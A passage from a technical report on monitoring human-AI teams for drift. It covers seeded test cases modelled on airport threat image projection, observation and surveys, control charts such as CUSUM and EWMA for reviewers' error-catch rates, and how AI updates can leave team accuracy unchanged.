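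A seeded case is one with a known answer that a tester places in the normal workflow to see how the team handles it. Experts have to settle the answer only once, and the tester can choose errors too rare to turn up in a random sample. Staff should know that seeded cases are in use, but not which cases they are.

#### Threat Image Projection

Airports have used seeded cases for more than twenty years. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether TIP inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the item, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. If not, staff inspect the bag.

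In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, with 1,199,838 insertions and 728 screeners. The system's target was to insert an item into 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%. The system drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every object from four angles. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

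Screeners' scores reflect luck as well as skill, because some screeners happen to get easier images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that reliability reached 0.7, a common minimum, after about 100 insertions per screener, as long as the images were hard enough to keep the average detection rate below 90%. When most screeners detect almost all the images, their scores are too similar to distinguish good screeners from poor ones.

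Buser and colleagues also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' TIP scores predicted their performance in these tests, which is good evidence that TIP measures a skill that matters. Earlier findings were mixed. Buser and colleagues cite work by Mitroff and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results in one analysis and none in a second data set.

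TIP can also show when screeners' attention fades during a shift, which a yearly test would not. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on.

The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosive detection, so the results concern people who search images themselves. People who check an AI's conclusions may behave differently. The study also supports comparing screeners with each other more than comparing a team with its own past, because scores would fall if the yearly replacement images were harder. To detect drift, a tester should keep some cases unchanged from one period to the next and compare results on those.

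#### How people learn to spot the seeds

Some of the inserted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from the airport where they worked. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected onto bags.

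These figures probably overstate how often screeners recognise a fake at work. The raters had an hour's introduction to the possible flaws, no queue of passengers, and a button that outlined the inserted item in red. When they judged each image as a whole, before looking for specific flaws, they called only 14% artificial. Even so, a screener who learns to look for flaws instead of weapons could have an excellent TIP score and still miss a real gun.

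In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned a comparison for the US Federal Aviation Administration of screeners' performance on fictional and real threats. In Britain, the contractor QinetiQ creates the fictional threats for the regulator and checks the quality of the resulting images, so the companies that the scores may embarrass don't make the test images themselves. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends using a large image library that represents the items screeners need to find, and allowing for how hard each image is.

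#### Seeding an AI-assisted workflow

A seeded insurance claim needs an AI recommendation as well as a known answer. The most realistic method is to take closed claims on which the current AI makes a mistake, change the personal details, and let the AI make the mistake again. The tester has to run each altered claim through the AI beforehand, since an update or even the new details could change its recommendation. Writing a wrong recommendation by hand gives the tester more control but risks testing reviewers on mistakes that the AI would never make.

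The set of seeded claims should cover the important types of error in known proportions. It should also include claims that the AI gets right. Otherwise, reviewers who recognise a seeded claim will know that the AI's recommendation is wrong, and the tester will learn nothing about the acceptance rate.

At a rate of 2%, the claims team would see 20 seeded cases for every 1,000 real ones. If the AI gets all 20 wrong, its error rate rises from 10% to 11.8%, which reviewers would hardly notice. But if the AI normally makes only one error in 1,000 cases, 20 seeded errors would make errors about twenty times as common. People detect common targets better than rare ones, which is partly why airports use TIP to give screeners something to find. In this second team, the seeded catch rate would therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch without the programme. Ending the programme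 would probably make the team worse at catching errors.

Preventing harm takes more work here than at an airport, where a fictional gun disappears at the press of a button. A seeded claim could trigger a payment, a letter or a fraud investigation. The company should block each of these at the last step, test the blocks before seeding begins, and remove the seeded claims from its financial records. It should also suspend seeding when a backlog builds up, so that seeded claims don't delay real customers. In a hospital, a fictional patient could take a bed or a scanner slot from a real one, so seeding old scans into a non-urgent reading queue is safer. For driving and similar work, AI errors should be seeded only in a simulator.

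Claims reviewers will look for giveaways just as screeners do, such as a customer with no history or a policy number out of sequence. Text is also easy to remember, and reviewers talk to each other. Every month or so, the tester can ask them to guess which recent claims were seeded. If they guess much better than chance, the tester should replace the seeded cases. The tester can also compare the reviewers' catch rate on seeded errors with their catch rate on real errors of the same type, as determined by experts.

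### Surveys and interviews

Logs and seeded cases can show that reviewers are catching fewer errors, but not why. Asking the reviewers is the quickest way to get an explanation, and it can uncover uses of the AI that leave no record. However, the answers can mislead if the people who respond aren't representative. A NIST participant complained that people tend to ignore automatic pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

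Suppose 20 of 200 users are unhappy with the AI. If half of the unhappy users answer a pop-up survey and only 5% of the others do, the organisation receives 10 replies from unhappy users and 9 from everyone else. It would conclude that most users are unhappy, when only 10% are. A change in who replies might also make quality appear to drop when it hasn't, or hide a real drop.

A survey works better if the organization chooses 40 users at random, gives them five minutes of paid time to answer, follows up with those who don't, and publishes the response rate with the results. Choosing different people each time spreads the burden. A useful question is "When did you last use the AI for something the training didn't cover?" Whatever the sampling method, people may still conceal a shortcut if they fear punishment for it.

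### Observation on the job

An observer can see things that people forget to mention because they do them every day. Airlines have a well-established method for this, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which a trained observer rides in the cockpit's spare seat on ordinary scheduled flights. The observer notes the difficulties the crew meets, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction, the errors the crew makes, and how the crew deals with both. A LOSA therefore includes errors that crews catch and correct, which accident reports leave out. The equivalent for a human-AI team is to record the errors the team catches as well as those it misses, because a catch may depend on a habit that the next reorganisation will remove.

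Management and the pilots' union agree on the terms of an audit in advance. Crews can turn the observer away, the notes leave out pilots' names, and the airline doesn't use them to discipline anyone. Before the analysis, representatives of both sides review the records to remove mistakes and misunderstandings. The airline then tells its pilots the findings, chooses a few problems to work on, and audits again some years later to see whether those problems have lessened.

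Most of this would suit a claims office, with some changes. Years between audits are too long if the supplier updates the AI every month, so a few days of observation after each large change would be more useful than one big study. Much of a reviewer's work is also harder to observe than a pilot's. An observer can see a pilot set the wrong altitude but can't see whether a reviewer has understood a paragraph, so they may need to go through some decisions with the reviewer afterwards. Anonymity is also harder to protect, because an airline can hide one crew among hundreds of flights, but everyone in an office of ten will recognise the reviewer who "handles most of the small-business claims".

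People also work more carefully when someone is watching, and evaluators can use the logs to measure how much. For example, reviewers might leave 22% of files unopened in a normal week but only 8% when an observer is present. Any shortcut they still take while observed is probably so normal to them that they no longer think of it as one.

Getting approval to observe a team can take longer than the observation itself. One NIST participant described waiting months for permission to run field studies that were officially exempt from full review. An organisation can avoid some of this delay by getting approval before launch for a standing observation programme that sets a fixed limit on what observers may record.

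### Exercises in a simulator or without the AI

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Testers can stage these failures in an exercise and measure whether people notice, how long they take to recover, and what they do first. Switching off the AI for a set of cases measures people's unaided skill. The tester should record the AI's version, the scenario and any help the participants received, because a later result is hard to compare with an earlier one if the exercise was easier. People are alert during an exercise, so their results show more about what they can do than what they usually do.

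AI-off exercises with real cases raise an ethical problem if the AI helps, because someone gets worse service so that the team can be measured. Using past cases avoids this. The team can also run the AI without showing its answer to the reviewer, then compare the two answers before the decision takes effect.

The nuclear industry has a model for using exercises to check that an earlier test result still holds. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the human side of a plant's design. A new control room must pass a validation of the complete system, including the people who run it. From the time it first loads fuel, the plant then needs a monitoring programme to give reasonable assurance that the validation's conclusions remain true.

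Nuclear plants have to track people's performance over time, but the NRC doesn't expect them to repeat the full validation periodically. They have to pay most attention to the actions that matter most for safety and detect a decline before it endangers the plant, for example during regular simulator training. Where they can't measure or simulate the real conditions, they should use the closest information they have. The monitoring programme must also look for the cause of a decline and check whether it could affect other tasks. A plant can build this into its existing training and problem-reporting systems, which keeps the extra cost down.

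After a plant modifies its control room, the NRC also wants it to monitor the restart. The plant should check whether habits from the old equipment interfere with the new, whether tasks that use both old and new equipment cause problems, and whether teamwork has suffered. Similar checks are useful after an AI update, because reviewers may keep checking for a mistake the new version no longer makes and overlook one it has started to make.

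NUREG-0711 is a guide for reviewers and doesn't offer evidence of how well such programmes detect decline. Its most useful idea for human-AI teams is to write down what the pre-release test concluded and then collect evidence on each conclusion. For example, a company could monitor whether its claims staff still catch at least half of the AI's errors on small-business claims. The decision not to repeat the full validation is less suited to these teams. It makes sense for a control room that changes rarely and under close supervision, but an AI can change so much in one update that the old conclusions no longer apply. The simulator also has to run the same version of the AI as the live system, or staff will practise with an outdated one.

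### Surveillance, privacy and closed networks

These methods give an employer a record of every click, hidden tests in the daily work and an observer at the next desk. Staff have good reason to object. Monitoring can also make its own data unreliable, because people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If managers discipline reviewers for unopened files, reviewers will open every file but read no more than before. The log will show a great improvement, but the catch rate will not change. NIST participants raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people use it as a target.

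In aviation, Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA) protect the individual and study the operation as a whole, while Threat Image Projection (TIP) identifies individual screeners, which can have serious consequences for them. Under EU rules, a screener whose score falls below a threshold must take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. These consequences are easier to defend when one missed bomb could kill hundreds of people and the employer has enough data to judge each screener fairly.

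Few human-AI teams have that much data. Buser and colleagues say that scores with consequences for a person should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. They find that reliability grows with the number of cases according to a standard formula, in which multiplying the number of cases by *k* changes a reliability of *R* to *kR* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). If reliability is 0.7 at 100 cases, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 cases and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The airport's screeners saw more than 400 insertions a year on average. If claims vary in difficulty as X-ray images do, a claims reviewer who sees two seeded cases a week would need more than three and a half years to reach 390, and both the reviewer and the AI would have changed by then.

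The LOSA approach is usually better for monitoring teaming drift, because managers rarely need to know who missed what to tell whether the team has changed. The company and its staff can agree beforehand on what the data are for, who can see them, when to delete them, and which rare events, such as suspected fraud by a reviewer, would justify identifying someone. Staff should also see the results. If monitoring shows that the workload is too high and the company reduces it, staff have a reason to cooperate next time.

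Removing names isn't enough to protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify a user, and they note that companies may be unable to share logs legally without consent. Reporting weekly totals for groups is safer, but it loses details such as the ten-minute decline in screeners' attention. A reasonable compromise is to let one small group analyse the detailed records for a limited time and release only the totals. The customers and patients in the records need protection too, and the staff can't consent on their behalf.

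Monitoring is also difficult on a closed network, which has no connection to the outside, and one NIST participant asked how to do it. The organisation can store the logs, run the analysis and train its own expert reviewers inside the network, then let an authorised person take approved totals out. This is enough to tell whether the team has changed, but it may not be enough to repair the AI, because the supplier's engineers can't examine the cases that went wrong unless they have clearance to work inside. If the supplier has no cleared staff, there is no good solution, and the organisation may have to build artificial cases that reproduce the fault without revealing anything secret.

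## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose an expert checks a random 50 of the claims team's 1,000 cases each week. The AI is wrong 10% of the time, so the expert finds about five AI errors a week, or 20 in four weeks, and records whether the reviewers caught each one. The reviewers caught 12 of the 20 last month and 8 of the 20 this month. The catch rate seems to have fallen from 60% to 40%, but the difference may be due to chance.

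### Why comparing this month with last month fails

With 20 errors a month and a true catch rate that stays at 60%, chance alone will produce a fall of 20 points or more in about one month-to-month comparison in eight. A manager who investigates every such fall will spend time on one or two a year that reflect no real change.

Even a stricter test is likely to give a false alarm eventually if the manager keeps repeating it. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time has a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year of monthly tests, and a 93% chance in a year of weekly ones.

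Comparing each month with the previous one also misses slow declines. A fall of two points a month is much smaller than the chance differences between months, which are typically about 15 points. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline is better, but it still treats each month separately, even though several slightly bad months in a row are stronger evidence of a decline than one.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how much ignoring earlier measurements delays the detection of a change. They compared two methods that each gave a false alarm once in 500 measurements on average. After the true average shifted by one standard deviation, the method that judged each measurement alone took an average of 54.6 measurements to raise an alarm, while the method that also gave weight to earlier measurements took 10.9.

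Finally, a change in the mix of cases can lower the catch rate even if the reviewers haven't changed, as the earlier example of obvious and subtle errors showed.

### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up the evidence for a change as each result arrives. The claims team's reviewers normally catch 60% of the AI's errors, and the company wants to detect a fall to 40%. The total starts at zero, rises by one for each error the reviewers miss, and falls by one for each error they catch, but it never goes below zero. When it reaches ten, the company investigates.

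The steps come from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is at the changed rate and at the normal rate. A miss has a probability of 0.60 if the catch rate has fallen to 40%, and 0.40 if it is still 60%. For a catch, the probabilities are the other way round. Taking logarithms allows the company to add the results instead of multiplying them:

missed error: ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ +0.405

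caught error: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −ln 1.5 ≈ −0.405

Both steps are the same size, so the company can count each as one. They would be unequal for most other pairs of rates.

Getting ten more misses than catches is about 58 times (1.5 to the power of 10) as likely at a 40% catch rate as at 60%. But the total restarts from zero many times, and each restart gives it another chance to reach ten by luck, so the odds that the reviewers have got worse aren't necessarily 58 to 1.

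The floor at zero stops past good work from hiding a later decline. Without it, a normal year at five checked errors a week would bring the total down to about −52. If the catch rate then fell to 40%, the total would take another 310 checked errors, or more than a year, to reach ten.

Steiner and Woodall (2016) simulate the same problem in *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons. The expected death rate was 10%, and six patients in a row died just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was above its limit in every run, but a popular alternative, which lets surgeons build up credit and has limits that widen over time, was beyond its limit in only 32%.

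#### How long the chart takes

At a 60% catch rate, the total falls by an average of 0.2 per error when it is above zero, so it reaches ten only by chance. The average time this takes is the sum of the average number of errors needed for each one-point step. Going from zero to one requires a single miss, which takes 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 errors on average. Each later step takes 2.5 errors plus 1.5 times the number for the step below, because the total sometimes falls and has to climb again. The ten steps therefore take 2.5, 6.25, 11.9 and so on up to 283 errors, which add up to 800.

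At a 40% catch rate, the first step takes 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7 errors, and each later one takes 1.7 plus two-thirds of the number for the step below. The ten steps take 1.7, 2.8, 3.5 and so on up to 4.9 errors, for a total of 40. For an alarm limit of *h* steps, the sums are:

average errors between false alarms = 15(1.5^*h* − 1) − 5*h*

average errors to detect the change = 5*h* − 10(1 − (2/3)^*h*)

The number of weeks needed to detect the change depends on how many AI errors the company checks each week. If it learns the right answer to every case quickly, it can check all 100 AI errors a week and will detect the change in under half a week. If it checks five a week, detection takes about eight weeks, and a false alarm occurs about once every three years.

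| Alarm limit | Errors between false alarms | Errors to detect the change | False alarms at 5 errors a week | Detection at 5 errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 16 | Every 15 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 8 | 329 | 30 | Every 15 months | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 800 | 40 | Every 3 years | 8 weeks |
| 12 | 1,871 | 50 | Every 7 years | 10 weeks |
| 15 | 6,478 | 65 | Every 25 years | 13 weeks |

Near a limit of ten, raising the limit by one cuts the rate of false alarms by about a third and delays detection by about five errors. A limit of ten would be a poor choice for the company that checks 100 errors a week, because it would get a false alarm every eight weeks. With a limit of 15, the company would go more than a year between false alarms and still detect the change within a week.

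An alarm is hard to interpret if the false-alarm rate is unknown. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, give the example of a method that raises five alarms in 500 observations. If the method normally gives a false alarm every 100 observations, there may have been no change at all, but if it gives one every 5,000, the alarms are probably real.

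Waiting times vary widely around these averages. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, prefers medians for this reason. In one of his simulations, the share of defective parts rose from 1% to 6%. Half the charts detected the rise within about 30 parts, and 95% did within about 100. On the claims team's chart, half of all false alarms would come within roughly 550 errors, or about two years at five a week, even though the average wait is three years.

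A correct alarm may also reflect a temporary problem. Crowder applied a chart to past records of an electronic part, and the chart signalled after four failures in 61 parts. The problem did not last, and the overall failure rate was 0.2%, below the 0.5% he treated as normal. The company should therefore keep collecting results after an alarm while it looks for the cause.

#### Smaller changes and an uncertain baseline

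The chart is much slower to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If the catch rate falls only to 50%, the chart takes 110 errors on average to raise an alarm, or 22 weeks at five errors a week. If the rate falls only to 55%, the smallest change worth acting on according to the earlier cost calculation, it takes about 254 errors, or nearly a year.

Checking more cases is a better remedy than designing the chart for a smaller change, which helps only a little. Steiner and Woodall simulated a rise in the death rate from 10% to 12.5% after the hundredth patient. A chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death was above its limit at patient 200 in 12% of runs, and one designed for the smaller rise would have signalled in 15%.

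The baseline is uncertain too. If the company estimated its 60% catch rate from 100 errors, the true rate could easily be 55%. The chart would then give an alarm every 254 errors on average, instead of every 800, even if the team had not changed. A baseline from several hundred errors is therefore worth the expense.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring should use tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after deployment in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator. One test they propose checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, and another checks whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. A team whose catch rate fell from 80% to 65% could fail a test with a ten-point margin but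 pass one with a 60% minimum. The company may want both tests, since the first detects drift and the second checks whether the team is still good enough.

#### Improvements and failed repairs

The company needs another chart to detect improvements. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes keeping one running score for deterioration and another for improvement. Swapping the plus and minus signs on the claims team's chart would not work, because the total would climb even at the normal 60% catch rate and give a false alarm about every 40 errors. To detect a rise from 60% to 80%, the new chart would add 0.29 for each catch and subtract 0.69 for each miss, based on the log-likelihood ratio, and would need its own alarm limit.

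After trying to fix a problem, the company can restart the total at five instead of zero, which Lucas and Saccucci call a head start. If the repair has failed and the catch rate is still 40%, the alarm comes after about 24 errors instead of 40. After a successful repair, the head start shortens the average wait for a false alarm only slightly, from 800 errors to 726.

### Gradual change and weighted averages

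On the claims team's chart, the total tends to rise only when the catch rate is below 50%. A rate that falls by two points a month takes five months to reach 50%, and one that settles at 52% may not trigger an alarm for a long time.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is another way to combine old and new results. Each caught error counts as 1 and each missed error as 0:

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest result

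The weight λ sets how quickly older errors lose influence on the average. Ross and colleagues use 0.2, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) repeats that suggestion but warns that a high weight makes the average sensitive to noise and a low one can delay detection. At 0.2, the latest ten errors carry almost 90% of the weight, and the average for a team with a steady 60% catch rate would typically be 16 points away from 60%. At 0.05, the latest 45 errors carry 90% of the weight, and the typical gap is about eight points.

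The lower weight probably suits the claims team, because a fall from 60% to 40% is only about 0.4 of the standard deviation of a single caught-or-missed result. Lucas and Saccucci found that, at the same rate of false alarms, a weight of 0.05 detected a shift of half a standard deviation after about 29 measurements, while a weight of 0.2 took about 42. Their figures assume normally distributed measurements, so the company should simulate its own data before choosing the weight and the alarm limit.

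Lucas and Saccucci found that EWMA and CUSUM detect changes about equally fast. EWMA, a weighted average, is easier for managers to interpret because they can read it as an estimate of the current catch rate, whereas a CUSUM total of seven means little to most people.

Ross and colleagues estimate the normal rate from all results so far, which is useful when nobody knows it beforehand, but they mostly assume sudden changes. In a gradual decline, the bad results would lower the estimated baseline too. The company can guard against this by comparing each full year's results with its original baseline. Five checked errors a week add up to 260 a year, enough to estimate the year's average catch rate to within about six points. Dolin and colleagues list detecting gradual decline from limited data as an open problem, especially within small groups of patients.

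### A better AI leaves fewer errors to check

Only the AI's errors provide information about the catch rate, so when the AI improves, it becomes harder to see that the reviewers are getting worse. The table shows how long it takes to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% in a team that handles 1,000 cases a week, with the alarm limit at ten.

| AI accuracy | AI errors a week | Detection if all are checked | Detection from 50 random cases a week |
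|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Under half a week | 8 weeks |
| 95% | 50 | Under a week | 16 weeks |
| 99% | 10 | 4 weeks | 80 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1 | 40 weeks | More than 15 years |

The decline also does less harm when errors are rare. At 99.9% accuracy, it adds about ten uncaught errors a year. If each costs $200, the company may reasonably decide that losing $2,000 a year doesn't justify an elaborate monitoring programme, though cost shouldn't be the only consideration where errors can kill people.

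Seeded errors can make up for a shortage of real ones. With ten seeded errors a week, detecting a change takes about four weeks however accurate the AI is, although people may catch seeded errors at a different rate than real ones.

#### Getting more from each expert check

Choosing cases where the AI is likely to be wrong makes each expert check more informative. Suppose the AI reports low confidence in 200 of the 1,000 claims, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. Fifty checks of these claims would find about 15 errors instead of five and cut the detection time from eight weeks to under three. But they would miss the errors the AI makes with high confidence, which reviewers may be most inclined to accept, so some of the checks should go to high-confidence claims.

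*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines two sampling methods. Stratified sampling divides cases into groups and samples from each. Importance sampling picks the more informative cases more often, then gives each of those cases less weight in the result. The paper proves that the combination can be more efficient than standard fixed designs, but identifies situations where it helps little.

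Uneven sampling can make a simple CUSUM miss a fall in the catch rate. The expert re-review described earlier covered every overruled recommendation but only a tenth of the accepted ones, so it found 60 caught errors and about four missed ones a week. If the catch rate fell to 40%, the re-review would find 40 caught errors and six missed ones, and the CUSUM total would stay near zero. The company can correct this by entering only a random tenth of the caught errors on the chart.

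Dolin and colleagues also discuss surrogate labels, which are easily available results used in place of the right answer. For example, a hospital might use readmission within 30 days instead of a 90-day outcome. The connection between the two can weaken over time, and a tester could mistake this for a change in the team.

Other methods don't need the right answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses disagreement between predictions to look for harmful changes in a model's performance. Under certain assumptions, it is guaranteed to raise few false alarms when the data change harmlessly. Such a method could warn the claims company that its AI is getting worse, but it can't measure the reviewers' catch rate.

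### Adjusting for difficulty

A CUSUM can allow for the difficulty of each case by changing the size of the steps. Missing an obvious error is stronger evidence of a problem than missing a subtle one. Steiner and Woodall give the formula for surgery, where *p* is a patient's expected chance of dying. For the claims team, *p* is the chance that reviewers at their baseline standard would miss the error:

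missed error: ln[*R* ÷ (1 − *p* + *R·p*)]

caught error: ln[1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *R·p*)]

*R* is the factor by which the odds of a miss would rise. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, the odds of a miss would rise from 0.67 (0.4 ÷ 0.6) to 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so *R* would be 2.25. Dividing the results by 0.405 puts them on the same scale as the earlier chart.

| AI error | Baseline chance of a miss | Step if missed | Step if caught |
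|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10% | +1.71 | −0.29 |
| Average | 40% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Subtle | 70% | +0.45 | −1.55 |

If subtle errors grew from half to four-fifths of all errors, the overall catch rate would fall from 60% to 42%, and the unadjusted chart would raise an alarm after about 47 errors on average. On the adjusted chart, the running total would still tend to fall. No simple formula gives the alarm limit once the steps differ, so the company has to find it by simulating the chart with its expected mix of cases.

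The expected chances come from a statistical model of earlier results. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* uses a model that converts a surgical patient's risk score into a chance of death, about 2.5% for a score of zero and 10% for a score of 20. The claims company should fit its model to baseline data and then keep it fixed. If it refits the model to each month's results, errors that reviewers have become worse at catching will count as harder to catch, and the adjustment will hide the decline.

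The company should also keep the unadjusted count of uncaught errors. Customers lose just as much from an error that was hard to spot, and a shift towards subtle errors may call for better tools or training even if the reviewers have not become worse at catching errors.

### Differences between reviewers

The run-length calculations assume that results are independent, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar. Suppose half the reviewers catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 40%. If the expert checks one reviewer's cases at a time, a long batch from a weaker reviewer can push the total to ten even though nobody has changed. Drawing each week's cases at random from the whole team largely prevents this. Results can also cluster by day, for instance when a system fault makes everyone rush.

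Errors clustered by reviewer give less information than the same number of errors from different reviewers. If a larger company with the same split draws ten reviewers at random from hundreds and checks ten errors from each, those 100 errors give only as much information about the average catch rate as 40 errors from 40 different reviewers.

Charting each person separately avoids mixing their results but needs far more data. In *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, one surgeon's chart of operating times first signalled at the 52nd operation. These charts gain a point after every operation, but a claims reviewer's chart would gain one only when the AI errs and an expert checks the case. With five checked errors a week shared among ten reviewers, detecting a fall in one reviewer's catch rate would take about 80 weeks.

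### Many indicators at once

A company may want separate charts for each claim type, error type and office. If it keeps 20 independent charts, each with a false alarm every three years, it will get a false alarm about every eight weeks. Raising the limit on each chart from 10 to 17 brings the overall rate back to about one every three years, but each chart then takes 15 weeks instead of eight to detect a change, assuming five checked errors a week per chart.

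It is usually better to choose two or three main measures in advance and use the others to help explain an alarm. An organisation that has to act on hundreds of indicators can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of its alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues point to methods for doing this when results arrive continuously. The charts often overlap in the cases they cover, so the same few bad cases may set off alarms on several of them.

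Before relying on any of these methods, the company can test them on old records. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 methods for detecting model drift by inserting artificial changes into seven real data sets, so they knew when each change began. Settings tuned on other data sets worked better than the default ones. For the claims team, a tester could pick a date at random, relabel a third of the caught errors after it as missed (which lowers a 60% catch rate to 40%), and see how long the alarm takes to go off. Cerqueira and colleagues first shuffled their data to remove any existing drift, but the claims company should keep its records in their original order, because shuffling would also remove the busy weeks and runs of similar cases that cause false alarms.

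## Re-testing the team when the AI is updated

Control charts are for changes that nobody knows about in advance, but the date of an AI update is known, so the organisation can test the team before and after it. Testing only the new version of the AI is not enough, because a more accurate AI does not always make a more accurate team.

### How a better AI can leave the team no better

Suppose the claims team's supplier offers a new version of the AI. The old version is right on 900 of 1,000 claims and the new one on 940, and both are right on 870. The new version fixes 70 of the old version's errors but makes 30 errors on claims the old version got right. Its other 30 errors are familiar because the old version made them too.

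Update compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 870 ÷ 900, or 96.7%. Suppose reviewers still accept 98% of correct outputs and catch 60% of familiar errors, but catch only 10% of the new errors, which occur on the kinds of claim where they have learned to trust the AI.

| Claims per week (invented) | Old version | New version |
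|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer accepts | 882 | 921 |
| AI right, reviewer overrules it | 18 | 19 |
| Familiar error, caught | 60 | 18 |
| Familiar error, missed | 40 | 12 |
| New error, caught | 0 | 3 |
| New error, missed | 0 | 27 |
| AI accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Team accuracy | 94.2% | 94.2% |

The update raised the AI's accuracy by four percentage points but left the team's accuracy unchanged, because reviewers now add only 0.2 points to the AI's accuracy, down from 4.2. If 40 rather than 30 of the new version's 60 errors had been new, team accuracy would have fallen to 93.7%, and the company would have been better off without the update.

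Team accuracy would rise to 95.7% if the reviewers learned to catch 60% of the new errors too, but the ten reviewers together notice only three new errors a week, so each has just one about every three weeks to learn from. Routine monitoring would also be slow to detect the drop in the overall catch rate from 60% to 35%. Fifty random checks a week would find only about three AI errors, so the cumulative sum chart with a limit of ten would take about ten weeks to raise an alarm.

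The example may even make the update look better than it is, because it assumes that reviewers immediately trust the AI on the 70 claims it now gets right. If they kept second-guessing the AI on those claims and accepted its answer on only 80% of them, team accuracy would be 93.0%.

With these two accuracies, compatibility could not be lower than 93.3%, because both versions must be right on at least 840 of the same claims, so 96.7% is not as high as it sounds. The number of new errors is easier to interpret. Here it is 30, half of the new version's errors.

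### The experiments behind update compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues borrowed the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older software still works with it. They applied it to human-AI teams in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Their example is a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

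Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on crowd workers, who played an online game in which they decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first, recommended an answer for each object. Players earned $0.04 for accepting a correct recommendation and lost $0.16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer computed for them, with no gain or loss. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so to make money players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

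Each player labelled 150 objects. Halfway through, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI, to 85%. In one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. In another, the new errors were a subset of the old ones; for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. In a third group, the updated version also failed on objects the old version had labelled correctly.

Compatible updates improved the team's score. After the incompatible update, players scored lower than people whose AI had not changed, even though the updated AI was more accurate. Their scores levelled off again once they had learned the new pattern.

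The payoffs made this result likely. A player who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the improvement was worth at most 15 cents, less than the player would lose by accepting one wrong recommendation. The game is therefore a reasonable model of work in which missing an error is far worse than making an unnecessary check, but a poor model of work in which the two are about equally bad.

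The game also differs from most jobs in what people can see. Players could not judge the objects themselves, whereas a claims reviewer may notice a wrong recommendation by reading the file, so an incompatible update might do less harm in a claims office. But players learned the result of every decision immediately. Reviewers who wait months for the result of an appeal, or never hear it, would take much longer to recover from such an update.

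#### Whether ordinary retraining is compatible

Bansal and colleagues then asked how compatible updates are when developers don't aim for compatibility. They trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000 for each of three prediction tasks: whether a convict will reoffend, whether a patient will die in hospital, and whether a borrower will fail to repay. They did this with both logistic regression and a simple neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random person who, say, reoffends than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

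| Task | Model | AUROC, old → new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 72% |
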